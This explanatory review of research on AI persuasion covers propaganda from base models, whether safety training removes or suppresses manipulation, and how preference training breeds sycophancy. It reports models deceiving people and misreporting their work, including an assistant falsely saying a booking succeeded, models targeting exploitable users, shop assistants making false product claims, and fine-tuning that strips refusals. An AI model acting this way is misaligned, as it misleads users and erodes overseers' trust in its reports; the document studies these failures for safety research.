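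"Preference optimization" and "reward modelling" also differed greatly in practice. The reward model in the 2025 study was trained on tens of thousands of conversations and chose among a dozen or more new replies at every turn. In the smaller study, the preference pairs came from the same collection of arguments as the SFT examples, so the model had little new to learn from them. The researchers also used a far lower learning rate, so each training step changed the model less. Preference optimization may therefore have barely changed what the model wrote, and its near-zero result doesn't show that the method can't increase persuasiveness.

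The format also differed. Participants read fixed texts and couldn't reply, so a model couldn't answer objections or respond with new facts.

There are reasons within the smaller study itself to give it less weight. The researchers didn't preregister their plan, and the data violated several assumptions of their main statistical test. Effects also depended on participants' initial opinions, so a single average hides some of the pattern. The GPT-4 result is especially odd because the model was prompted to persuade and given personal information about each reader, yet it did no better than neutral text. In the 2024 experiment, GPT-4 Turbo's messages were among the most persuasive. Something about the smaller study's texts, issues or measure may have made GPT-4's arguments look weaker than they were.

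The study shows that a small team can make a small open model more persuasive with cheap fine-tuning. It shows very little about what pretraining contributed, because every version of the model had already been through Meta's post-training, the modification to reduce refusals, and training on the conspiracy pages.

### Has anyone tested an untouched base model on people?

None of the results so far comes from an untouched base model, so they can't show how persuasive a model is straight after pretraining. Despite its name, the "Base" condition in the 2025 study used open models fine-tuned on 100,000 ordinary conversations and commercial models as released, without extra training for persuasion.

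The 2024 experiment started with 22 base models, but Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned each on 10,000 examples of instructions and answers before testing them, because the base models couldn't write persuasive messages on request reliably enough to compare.

A pilot for that experiment comes closer to answering the question. The researchers fine-tuned three copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model, each on 10,000 examples from a different public dataset. They compared messages from these copies with messages from Meta's own chat version, which had much more extensive post-training. Among 2,325 participants, they found no significant difference in persuasiveness between any of the four models.

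A light round of general instruction training apparently made the model as persuasive as Meta's full post-training did, which suggests that the model already had most of the skill after pretraining. But each version wrote only 30 messages, so the pilot could have missed a difference of a few points. It also tested single messages from a model released in 2023, when Meta's post-training was much lighter than what leading developers do now.

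An even older study comes closest to testing an untouched base model. In December 2021, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) tested articles by GPT-3 davinci on 8,221 Americans. OpenAI calls the original davinci a base model in its documentation for the replacement, *davinci-002*, and explains that such models "are not trained with instruction following".

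Since davinci couldn't follow a request for propaganda, the researchers gave it text to continue. The prompt contained three real propaganda articles on unrelated subjects, followed by a sentence or two from the article they wanted it to imitate. The originals came from covert campaigns probably run by Iran or Russia. One article claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US-Mexico border.

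Among people who hadn't read an article on the subject, 24.4% agreed with its main claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read davinci's version. Two of davinci's 18 articles didn't make the intended claim, and without them the difference between davinci's articles and the originals was no longer statistically significant. When the researchers also improved the prompts and picked the best of three articles on each subject, agreement reached 52.7%, higher than for the original propaganda.

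For an earlier report, *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used GPT-3 in 2021 to write short political messages. Twice as many survey respondents opposed sanctions on China after reading five messages that people had selected. This result is harder to interpret because the report's summary doesn't specify which version of GPT-3 wrote the messages, and because people's selection contributed to the effect.

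The davinci experiment shows that a model can write effective propaganda without any training as an assistant, which is strong evidence that post-training doesn't have to teach persuasion from scratch. It is weaker evidence about tactics, because the model may have borrowed techniques from the three example articles it was shown. The experiment also measured agreement with a factual claim. Many readers had probably never thought about Saudi Arabia and the border wall, and may have believed the claim simply because the article stated it, so a plain but credible news report might have persuaded them just as well.

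Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests a base model and its own later checkpoints on people in the same way. Olmo 3 would be suitable for one. Researchers could give every version the same few example articles to continue, so that the base model wouldn't be at a disadvantage for not following instructions, and then show the results to readers. A few hundred readers per stage would probably be too few to detect the gains from each stage if they are as small as those in the 2025 study, which were two or three points on a 100-point scale.

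## Does safety training remove manipulation or only suppress it?

GPT-3 davinci could write effective propaganda with no training as an assistant, so safety training has an existing ability to remove or suppress.

### Training a model to write neutral news

Fine-tuning can reduce the visible tactics. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) asked the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model for news articles that took an extreme position on a given thesis. They instructed it to leave out opposing views, sound passionate and urgent, and aim to manipulate the reader. Meta had already trained this model to be a safe assistant, but a detector classified 77% of its articles as propaganda. The figure was 99% for GPT-4o and Mistral Small 3, while GPT-4, o1, o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the request.

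The researchers then built 1,000 pairs of articles. Each pair had a propagandistic and a neutral article on the same thesis, one from a news site and the other written by Llama. They trained one copy of the model with SFT on the neutral articles alone and another with DPO on the pairs. They trained a third copy with ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), which teaches a model to imitate the good answer, as SFT does, and lowers the odds of the bad one in the same step. Finally, they asked each copy to write propaganda on 250 new theses.

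| Version of Llama 3.1 | Articles classed as propaganda | Techniques per article |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 77% | 24.1 |
| After DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| After SFT | 14% | 5.7 |
| After ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

The last column counts five techniques: name-calling, emotionally loaded language, appeals to fear, exaggeration or minimization, and flag-waving (playing on loyalty to a nation or group). The researchers used a separate classifier to detect each technique, sentence by sentence. They also built one to detect attempts to cast doubt on people, but dropped it because it agreed poorly with human raters.

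These are large effects. The detector also flagged 14.4% of the articles the original model wrote when asked for neutral news, so the SFT and ORPO copies wrote articles that looked about as neutral even when asked for propaganda. Two human raters checked 50 of the ORPO articles. One rated 49 as non-propaganda, and the other rated all 50 that way.

The classifiers mostly respond to wording, though. They flagged a remark that sugar prices were "languishing" as loaded language, and a prayer for a state hit by an earthquake as flag-waving. None of them detects missing facts, so a calm, one-sided article could contain almost none of the techniques they count. The DPO copy may have written articles like this. It used slightly fewer techniques than the SFT copy, but the detector classed twice as many of its articles as propaganda, presumably because of something the five classifiers don't measure.

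The test prompt wasn't in the fine-tuning data, so the effect doesn't depend on the exact wording of the training prompts. But Jose and colleagues tested only that prompt, and they didn't train the models any further to see whether the propaganda came back. The results therefore can't show whether the models had forgotten how to write propaganda or had only learned to answer such requests with neutral news.

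### Will released models argue for harmful causes?

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, tested models as companies release them. Their Attempt to Persuade Evaluation has 600 claims, which range from harmless facts and opinions to conspiracy theories and incitement to violence and other serious crimes. The researchers tell a model to persuade a user of each claim. A second model plays the initially doubtful user, and a third judges whether each reply attempts persuasion. This judge agreed with the majority of three human raters 84% of the time.

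The evaluation measures whether a model will try to persuade someone of something harmful. It doesn't track which tactics the model uses, so an honest argument and an invented statistic both count as attempts.

In 2025, AI models often tried to persuade people of harmful claims when asked to. All ten models tested argued for every harmless claim. On the plainly harmful ones, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried more than half the time, and even the fairly cautious Claude 4 Opus tried about 30% of the time. The team that tested them later pointed out that leading models almost always refuse when someone asks directly for help with a crime. Safety training had apparently taught the models to recognize those requests, but not requests to persuade someone else to commit a crime. That looks more like a learned response to certain requests than a general loss of the ability or willingness to do harm.

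Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, ran the test again on newer models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 now made almost no attempts on plainly harmful claims. Gemini 3 Pro attempted nearly all of them, although Google had greatly reduced the problem in Gemini 2.5 after the researchers reported it. (Gemini 3 Pro is a different model, so this isn't a case of one model relapsing.)

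Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour also depended heavily on how much it reasoned before answering. It tried to persuade on about 90% of the plainly harmful claims at the low reasoning setting and about 25% at the high one. The weights are presumably the same at both settings, so testing only the high setting would have made the model look much safer than it is. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at both settings.

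GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused much less often when asked to promote conspiracy theories or argue for weakening human control of AI, rejecting only 15% to 20% of these requests. In a five-week student project, Begmuratov (2026) found that four open models promoted conspiracy claims 85% to 100% of the time, and that the safety training of small models worked less well in Uzbek. The project is too small to prove much, but a safeguard that weakens when the user changes language is unlikely to have removed the underlying ability.

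### Promoting conspiracy theories to real people

Researchers can't ethically test whether a model can incite volunteers to murder, but they can test whether it can persuade them of conspiracy theories if they correct the false claims afterwards. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) did so in four studies with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, talked to a model that argued for or against the theory, and then rated their belief again.

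The first study used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed, and the second used the ordinary version. In the third, the researchers told the ordinary version to use only accurate and truthful arguments. In the fourth, they explicitly allowed four newer models with normal safeguards to invent evidence.

| Model | Tried to promote the theory | False claims when promoting | Belief after promotion | Belief after refutation |
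|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 97% | 26.5% | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 22.8% | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | 85% | 5.9% | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, the models promoted conspiracy theories about as well as they refuted them, though refutation produced more very large changes in belief. In the first study, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. A second conversation that corrected the false claims undid the damage, at least straight away, and left participants believing the theory less than they had at the start.

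The first two rows are the most useful for judging safety training. Removing GPT-4o's safeguards barely changed how often or how well it promoted a conspiracy theory, because the ordinary version already complied. OpenAI's post-training had left this behaviour largely unchanged, at least when the model was prompted for it.

Telling GPT-4o to be accurate did more than those safeguards. In an experiment by Costello and colleagues, the instruction cut the model's effect on belief by roughly two thirds when it was asked to argue for a theory, while refutation worked about as well as before. Part of the fall came from conversations in which the model wouldn't argue for the theory. In those conversations, it often began by listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief dropped by 14.4 points. But even when the model did promote the theory, its effect was only 64% of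 what it usually was.

The remaining effect came largely from true statements. The model selected suggestive facts, left out context, and juxtaposed facts to imply something false. Researchers call this paltering, the hard case of one-sided truth discussed earlier. GPT-4o had also used many accurate claims in the earlier studies, so the instruction didn't create the tactic. It removed most of the lies but left the selective use of facts, which neither a fact-checker nor the propaganda classifiers would reliably catch.

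GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last study, behaved very differently when told to promote the theory. It complied in only 21.4% of conversations, refused outright in 15.6%, and argued against the theory in 62.5%. Belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points on average, and only 3.6% of the model's claims were false. So OpenAI evidently made a model resist this kind of request without making it any less able to change people's minds. The study doesn't show how well GPT-5.2 could promote conspiracy theories if someone got past that resistance.

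### What the developers report

Developers, unlike outsiders, can compare their released models with "helpful-only" versions that lack the same safeguards. Anthropic uses helpful-only versions to test whether a model could run an influence campaign. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the test as Anthropic introduced it, describes a simulated social media platform with moderators and other obstacles. In one scenario, the model runs a network of fake supporters to discourage people from voting.

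Anthropic found that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 fell well short of running such an operation by itself, and that the fully trained model refused. The helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1, its successor in these tests, did better, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) puts its score within the range associated with the company's "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic calls the result inconclusive because the test seems to have become too easy to separate strong models and the targets were simulated people.

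These results are consistent with suppression but don't establish it. They show that a model with the same pretraining can manipulate when it lacks the safeguards. To show that the released model still can, Anthropic would have to start from that model and get it to manipulate again.

The same document also reports that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to follow a system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever deploys a model) that asked it to say things it knew to be false, if it judged the harm to be low. This is closer to everyday manipulation, such as inventing a deadline for a pottery class. A model that refuses to run a propaganda network can still lie to a customer about how many places are left.

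Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) treats harmful manipulation as one of four main areas of severe risk. According to Kowal and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro showed a greater propensity to manipulate than earlier models, but Google saw no evidence that it was more effective. They think this conclusion understates the risk, because the average odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5, and the uncertainty was so large that the test could hardly have confirmed an increase of any size.

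Low rates in a developer's tests also need careful reading. In a September 2026 update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings. Gemini's two reasoning settings illustrate why.

### Base models refuse too

If safety training only suppresses behaviour, part of the mechanism that suppresses it may also come from pretraining. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful requests to three small base models and to the chat models built from them. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and the chat models refused 90%. Both kinds refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models weren't refusing at random.

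The researchers then extracted a "refusal direction" from the activations on harmful and harmless requests, much as others later did for persona vectors. Adding it to the base models' activations made the models refuse over 88% of harmful requests. In Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, the same direction controlled refusal before and after chat training, so the training seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism.

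An obvious objection is that these "base" models may already have received a fair amount of safety training indirectly, through their pretraining data. Developers trained both models after ChatGPT came out, so the data may well contain ChatGPT's refusals. Readers of the post also pointed out that Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's data, and that Alibaba had added synthetic text and instructions to the data for Qwen 2, the successor to Qwen 1.5.

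The third model, LLaMA 1, predates ChatGPT and still refused about half of the harmful requests. But its refusals were short and blunt, unlike the other models', and steering often made it say that it didn't understand or couldn't help. The refusal direction also transferred less well between the base model and its chat version. Chat training may have built more of LLaMA 1's refusal mechanism from scratch, but the model was also weaker, which could explain some of the difference.

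Pretraining data contains people who refuse to take part in wrongdoing as well as people who do wrong, so a base model learns to write both, not just manipulation. Safety training can make the refusals more likely without changing what the model has learned about propaganda or swindling. But refusal can only be part of the answer, because a model may invent a deadline when asked for an ordinary sales email, a request it would not classify as harmful.

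### How the behaviour comes back

A direct way to test for suppression is to weaken a model's safeguards and see what it does. Kowal and colleagues (2025) did this by fine-tuning GPT-4o further. The ordinary model had refused 10% to 40% of plainly harmful requests, depending on the category. The altered model refused 0% to 3% and argued for nearly everything it was asked to.

For requests like these, suppression is by far the most natural interpretation. The altered model became more willing to write the arguments, but it didn't need to be taught rhetoric to do so. The conspiracy experiments also suggest that weakening the safeguards didn't make GPT-4o noticeably better at persuading people.

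Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Persuasion*, tested whether further training can make a model persuade people when nobody has asked it to. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, and the same 600 claims, but left out the instruction to persuade. A simulated user said they disagreed with a claim, and a judge model checked whether the reply tried to persuade them that it was true.

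The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on persuasive arguments about harmless subjects, after removing the 280 of 1,294 that were deliberately deceptive. They fine-tuned another copy on malicious answers that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote to portray an evil assistant. The table shows how often each version argued for the claim.

| Type of claim | Original chat model | After benign persuasion | After malicious answers |
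|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% | 70% |
| Weakening human control of AI | 25% | 33% | 59% |
| Plainly harmful | 0% | 4% | 82% |

The first row is surprising because none of the arguments in the benign set promoted a conspiracy theory, yet training on them more than doubled the rate at which the model promoted one. The original model usually acknowledged several points of view, whereas the fine-tuned one tended to argue for one side. A company that trains a shopping assistant to be more persuasive could plausibly cause a similar change by accident.

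The rise from 0% to 4% on plainly harmful claims is much less certain. It comes from only 100 claims and a single reported training run on one model, so the four attempts could be luck. A score of zero also doesn't prove that a behaviour is gone. A model with a true rate of 3% would still make no attempts on 100 claims about one time in twenty.

Chang and colleagues steered a model with persona vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up). The steered models showed the expected traits but didn't consistently persuade more often, and they never argued for a plainly harmful claim. A vector made from examples of persuasion did no better. At least in this model, playing an evil character and trying to change someone's mind seem to be fairly separate.

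### Restored or newly taught?

If safety training only suppresses a tactic, both steering and brief retraining should bring it back. In this experiment, retraining brought the tactic back but steering didn't, so the retraining may have taught the tactic again rather than uncovered it.

Each example in the benign set paired a user's claim with an argument for it from the assistant. A model could learn from a thousand of these to argue for any claim it is given, including conspiracy theories, even if it had no dormant habit of promoting them. The malicious set is even harder to interpret as a test of suppression, because its examples show the assistant behaving badly. The model may have generalized from them in the same way as in emergent misalignment.

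On the other hand, the benign examples can't have taught the model what people say in favour of conspiracy theories. It must have learned that in earlier training, and the capability survived. The most likely explanation for the first row is that fine-tuning gave the model a new tendency to take sides, and the model then used arguments it already knew.

It isn't clear that there was an old propensity to restore. Chang and colleagues' "base" model is Qwen's finished chat model, and they didn't test the version from before post-training. If that version rarely argued for conspiracy theories unprompted, then post-training had little to suppress, and the 59% rate reflects a new habit. If it often did, it is more plausible that an old habit returned.

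The speed of the change also doesn't show whether safety training removed the behaviour or only suppressed it. Wang and colleagues also needed very little training to make a misaligned GPT-4o behave well again, so if quick learning proved that a behaviour had been suppressed all along, it would prove this of good behaviour too. To help settle this, researchers could train a second copy of the chat model on balanced discussions of the same harmless subjects and find out how much of the change comes from fine-tuning in general. They could also give the persuasive arguments to the true base model and see whether it starts from a higher rate.

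So far, there is good evidence that safety training only suppresses manipulation in cases where a model refuses an explicit request for it. The manipulative behaviour varies with the wording of the request and the amount of reasoning, and it returns readily when someone weakens the safeguards. There is much less evidence about manipulation that nobody requested, such as a customer might encounter in a sales email.

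None of these experiments tracks a named tactic, such as false urgency or appeals to guilt, from a base model to the released assistant. Jose and colleagues counted named techniques but started from a chat model. Kissane and colleagues compared base and chat models but looked only at refusals. Akbulut and colleagues counted false urgency and appeals to guilt, but only in the finished Gemini 3 Pro.

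Researchers could combine the three approaches by asking every Olmo 3 checkpoint for the same sales emails, first without mentioning tactics and then with an explicit request to pressure the buyer. They would then count the invented deadlines in each email. Any example emails given to the base model to continue would have to contain no deadlines, because the model could copy them.

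## Does training on human approval turn persuasion on the rater?

Developers use safety training to make manipulation rarer, but preference optimization, another part of post-training, could make it more common. It rewards the answers that raters prefer, and raters are as open to persuasion as anyone else.

Training on human approval rewards answers that seem right to the rater. When the rater can check answers, the ones that seem right usually are right. For example, a rater who knows that a pottery class has ten free places will mark down an email claiming there are two. But a rater who can't check has to go by appearances, and may well prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. Training then makes confident answers more common, whether or not they are correct.

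Raters may be unable to check a model's work because they lack time or expertise, or because they see only part of what it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a post on this last problem, gives the example of a model that answers a question the way the user hopes and changes a file out of sight to make the answer look true.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that raters usually judge advice before anyone knows how it turned out. For example, a shopper rates the assistant at the end of the chat, before the television arrives. The rating therefore depends on how satisfied the shopper expects to be, which the assistant has been influencing throughout the conversation.

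### How a bias among raters becomes a habit of the model

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) mathematically analyze one kind of pleasing answer, the kind that agrees with a user's false belief. Suppose a user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question and adds that they aren't sure. Some of the model's possible replies agree with the user, and the rest correct the mistake.

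The bias first has to get from the raters into the reward. The usual reward model assumes that the chance of raters preferring reply a to reply b depends only on the difference between the two replies' scores:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Rearranging this gives r(a) − r(b) = ln(P / (1 − P)), the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer a. If raters choose an agreeing reply over a correcting one 60% of the time, the agreeing reply scores about 0.41 higher. Shapira and colleagues average these log-odds over all pairs of an agreeing and a correcting reply. If the average is positive, and the reward model can fit the raters' choices exactly, agreeing replies score higher on average.

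A few cases in which raters firmly reject agreement can outweigh many mild preferences for it, because the reward depends on the average log odds rather than the share of votes. Suppose the agreeing reply wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, perhaps because the agreement there is absurd. Raters still choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log odds are −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction.

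Real raters seem to have this bias. Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. A rater might find agreement kinder, or might share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, because that person holds the belief.

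The next step is optimization. Using the reweighting formula for preference optimization, they calculate how much the rate of agreement changes:

new rate − old rate = p(1 − p)(m_agree − m_correct) / Z

Here p is the old model's rate of agreement, m_agree is the average of exp(r/β) over its agreeing replies, and m_correct is the same average over its correcting replies. Z is p × m_agree + (1 − p) × m_correct. The paper's β is the inverse of the β used here. If the old model agrees 20% of the time and m_agree is twice m_correct, the new model agrees 33% of the time.

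The direction of the change depends only on which of the two averages is larger. Its size depends on both the difference in reward and p(1 − p), which is close to zero for a model that almost never agrees with false beliefs. Such a model will change little unless the difference is very large.

Stronger optimization can reverse the direction of a change. When β is large, the new model stays close to the old one, and the group of replies with the higher average reward becomes more common. When β is small, exp(r/β) grows so quickly with r that a few replies with extreme scores can dominate a group's average of exp(r/β). A reward that favours correction on average could therefore produce more agreement if a few agreeing replies score exceptionally well.

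To test how often reward models score agreement above correction, the researchers took factual questions and added pressure from a user, such as a suggested wrong answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies averaged higher scores on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

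They then generated several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward leaned toward agreement and reduced it on the others. This supports the predicted direction of the effect, but on most of these prompts the reward favoured correction. Whether preference optimization makes a model more sycophantic overall depends on the mixture of prompts and the strength of each preference. In their one comparison, a model after RLHF was more sycophantic than its counterpart after supervised fine-tuning.

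Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty, λ, from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief:

λ = β × ln(m_agree / m_correct), or zero if that is negative

In the example above, the penalty is 0.69β, and it brings the rate of agreement back to exactly 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that agree no more often than the old one did, the corrected model has the lowest KL divergence from the one that ordinary RLHF would have produced.

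This result describes an ideal correction, and the researchers haven't trained a model with it. A developer would need to detect which users are mistaken and which replies agree with them, even by implication, and a model might learn to get around the detector. Earlier researchers did reduce sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward, so the general approach is workable. But the correction only stops preference optimization from adding sycophancy. It doesn't reduce any that the model already had from pretraining or supervised fine-tuning.

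### A disputed experiment with human raters

A model can please a rater in ways other than agreement. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary preference training makes wrong answers more convincing in general. The study became well known, but its results are now in serious doubt.

In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice. The researchers first trained the base model to imitate answers and arguments from an earlier study of debate, then applied RLHF. They tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' replies. In the second task, a coding model earned a reward for passing the two easiest tests for each program it wrote, because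 the researchers had found that human evaluators mostly rely on a few simple tests.

They then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs, allowing three minutes per answer and ten per program. The judges earned more for correct verdicts. The last column shows how often they accepted a wrong output as right, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

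| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Judges' overall error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled the judges far less often.

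In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the code and reported major bugs. They argue that the bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit, and may explain much of the findings. When they fixed the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims.

*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* acknowledges that its own evidence isn't comprehensive, so the question is still open. The numbers in the table may still describe how those judges evaluated those outputs, but they don't show that a normal round of RLHF teaches models to mislead humans, which was the main claim.

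### The simulated shop

The experiment closest to selling, in *RLHS*, uses no human judges during training. It simulates a shop where an assistant helps a customer choose among three products. The assistant has a list of each product's features. The customer can see at most the prices and has one essential requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television.

Llama-3.1-70B played the customer. It compared conversations with two shop assistants and chose the service it found more satisfactory, without seeing the list of features. The researchers used about 10,000 of these comparisons to train two smaller models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, as assistants. The simulated customer is a reasonable stand-in for a person here, since its preference matched that of the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios checked.

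In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) then examined what the trained assistants told customers. They focused on the cheapest product because the customer would be happiest to hear that it had the required feature. They varied what the assistant knew about the product, and the table shows how often it claimed that the product had the feature.

| Feature of the cheapest product | Llama 3 before | Llama 3 after | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after |
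|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

After training on approval, both assistants told most customers that the cheapest product met their needs, almost regardless of whether it did. More than 80% of the trained assistant's replies received the top satisfaction rating.

The researchers borrow the word "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech that aims to influence people without regard for whether it is true. They count four tactics:

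- **Empty rhetoric** sounds persuasive but contains no useful information, such as praise for a car's "style, charm, and adventure".
- **Paltering** is the selective use of true statements described earlier, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risk.
- **Weasel words** are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm claim, as in "may help in some cases".
- **Unverified claims** are confident assertions without evidence.

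All four became more common in the shop, with published increases of 57.8% for paltering, 55.6% for unverified claims, 39.8% for empty rhetoric and 26.8% for weasel words. One customer asked for the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Before training, the assistant correctly recommended a $302 model. After training, it recommended a $268 model that "may meet your requirement", although its list didn't specify that model's filter. It also called the vacuum cleaner a popular choice among customers, which nothing in its instructions supported.

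Paltering also became more harmful to the customer. The researchers scored each purchase from −1, for a product without the required feature, to 1, for the cheapest product that had it. With the other three tactics held constant, paltering was associated with a score 0.49 lower before training and 0.89 lower after training, when it was the most harmful of the four.

These labels are less reliable than the table of claims. A judge model assigned them, and when people labeled similar replies, they agreed with each other only slightly better than chance. The judge matched the human majority on 70% to 90% of items. The effect was also much smaller outside the shop. In a test with 100 kinds of assistant, the four tactics rose by about 8% to 10%.

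A separate measure, the Bullshit Index, compares what a model claims with what it appears to believe:

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

For each statement, p is the probability the model assigns to the statement being true when the researchers ask it a direct multiple-choice question. The variable y is 1 if the model told the customer the statement was true and 0 if it said the statement was false, and r is the correlation between p and y. An honest model has a correlation near 1 and an index near 0. A model that consistently lies also has an index near 0, because its claims depend on its beliefs in reverse. An index near 1 means that the model's claims depend little on its beliefs.

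The index rose by 0.285 after training. Liang and colleagues conclude that the assistant had become less committed to reporting the information it had, rather than much more confused about the products. The table of claims is consistent with this. However, a model that answers yes to nearly every question will almost automatically have a high index, so the index can't distinguish indifference to truth from a habit of giving good news.

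### When the users are the raters

Unlike the customers in the shop, real users don't all want the same kind of good news, and a model that talks to them directly can detect those differences. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when developers train a model on users' own reactions, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

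The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to be safe, and had other language models play the users. The conversations covered four situations: therapy-like chats, travel bookings, advice on whether to try something harmful, and political questions. After each round, they trained the model on the replies with the best and worst feedback and repeated the process with the new model.

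Within a few rounds, the model learned to exploit the feedback. In the booking conversations, a technical error prevented the booking, but users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In the therapy chats, it learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft when users wanted encouragement.

Not every real user would reward such advice, so the researchers made only some users "gameable", meaning that they gave good feedback to harmful replies, while the rest preferred sensible ones. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while still giving the others appropriate advice.

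This makes the behaviour hard to detect. The manipulative models often scored about the same as the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and when 2% of users were gameable, there was no difference. When the researchers let a model trained with gameable users reason in writing before it answered, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

The remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little to stop the harmful advice, even when they made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the models' scores on the standard tests. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped and stopped the booking assistant from lying about its success, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether the weather was right for the trip.

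The study's main weakness is that language models played all the users. Williams and colleagues answered this partly by citing Wen and colleagues' results with real people. That support is now much weaker, and one of the critics who found the bugs is Carroll, who led this study with Williams. The model was also small and dates from 2024. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so with real users.

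Feedback from real users did contribute to a failure in 2025. On 25 April, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT, that made it conspicuously sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

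The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

The checks before release relied heavily on the same kind of approval. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

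The episode fits the formal account well, including the conjecture about people who rate replies to their own prompts. It is weaker evidence about cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once, didn't publish separate results for each change, and described its explanation as an early assessment. OpenAI also didn't report any sign that the model singled out vulnerable users, which the model in the simulations did.

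### Redirected or discovered?

The rates before training help to show whether these are old tactics redirected toward the rater or new ones taught by the reward.

Before training on approval, Llama 3 already made false claims in the shop in 20.9% of replies when the feature was unspecified and 11.8% when it was absent. Training multiplied the odds of such a claim by about 21 in the first case and 16 in the second. By the reweighting formula, a reward advantage of roughly 3β is enough to do that, although this is a rough calculation that treats all the customers as one. The model didn't have to discover a new behavior, because training made an existing one much more frequent.

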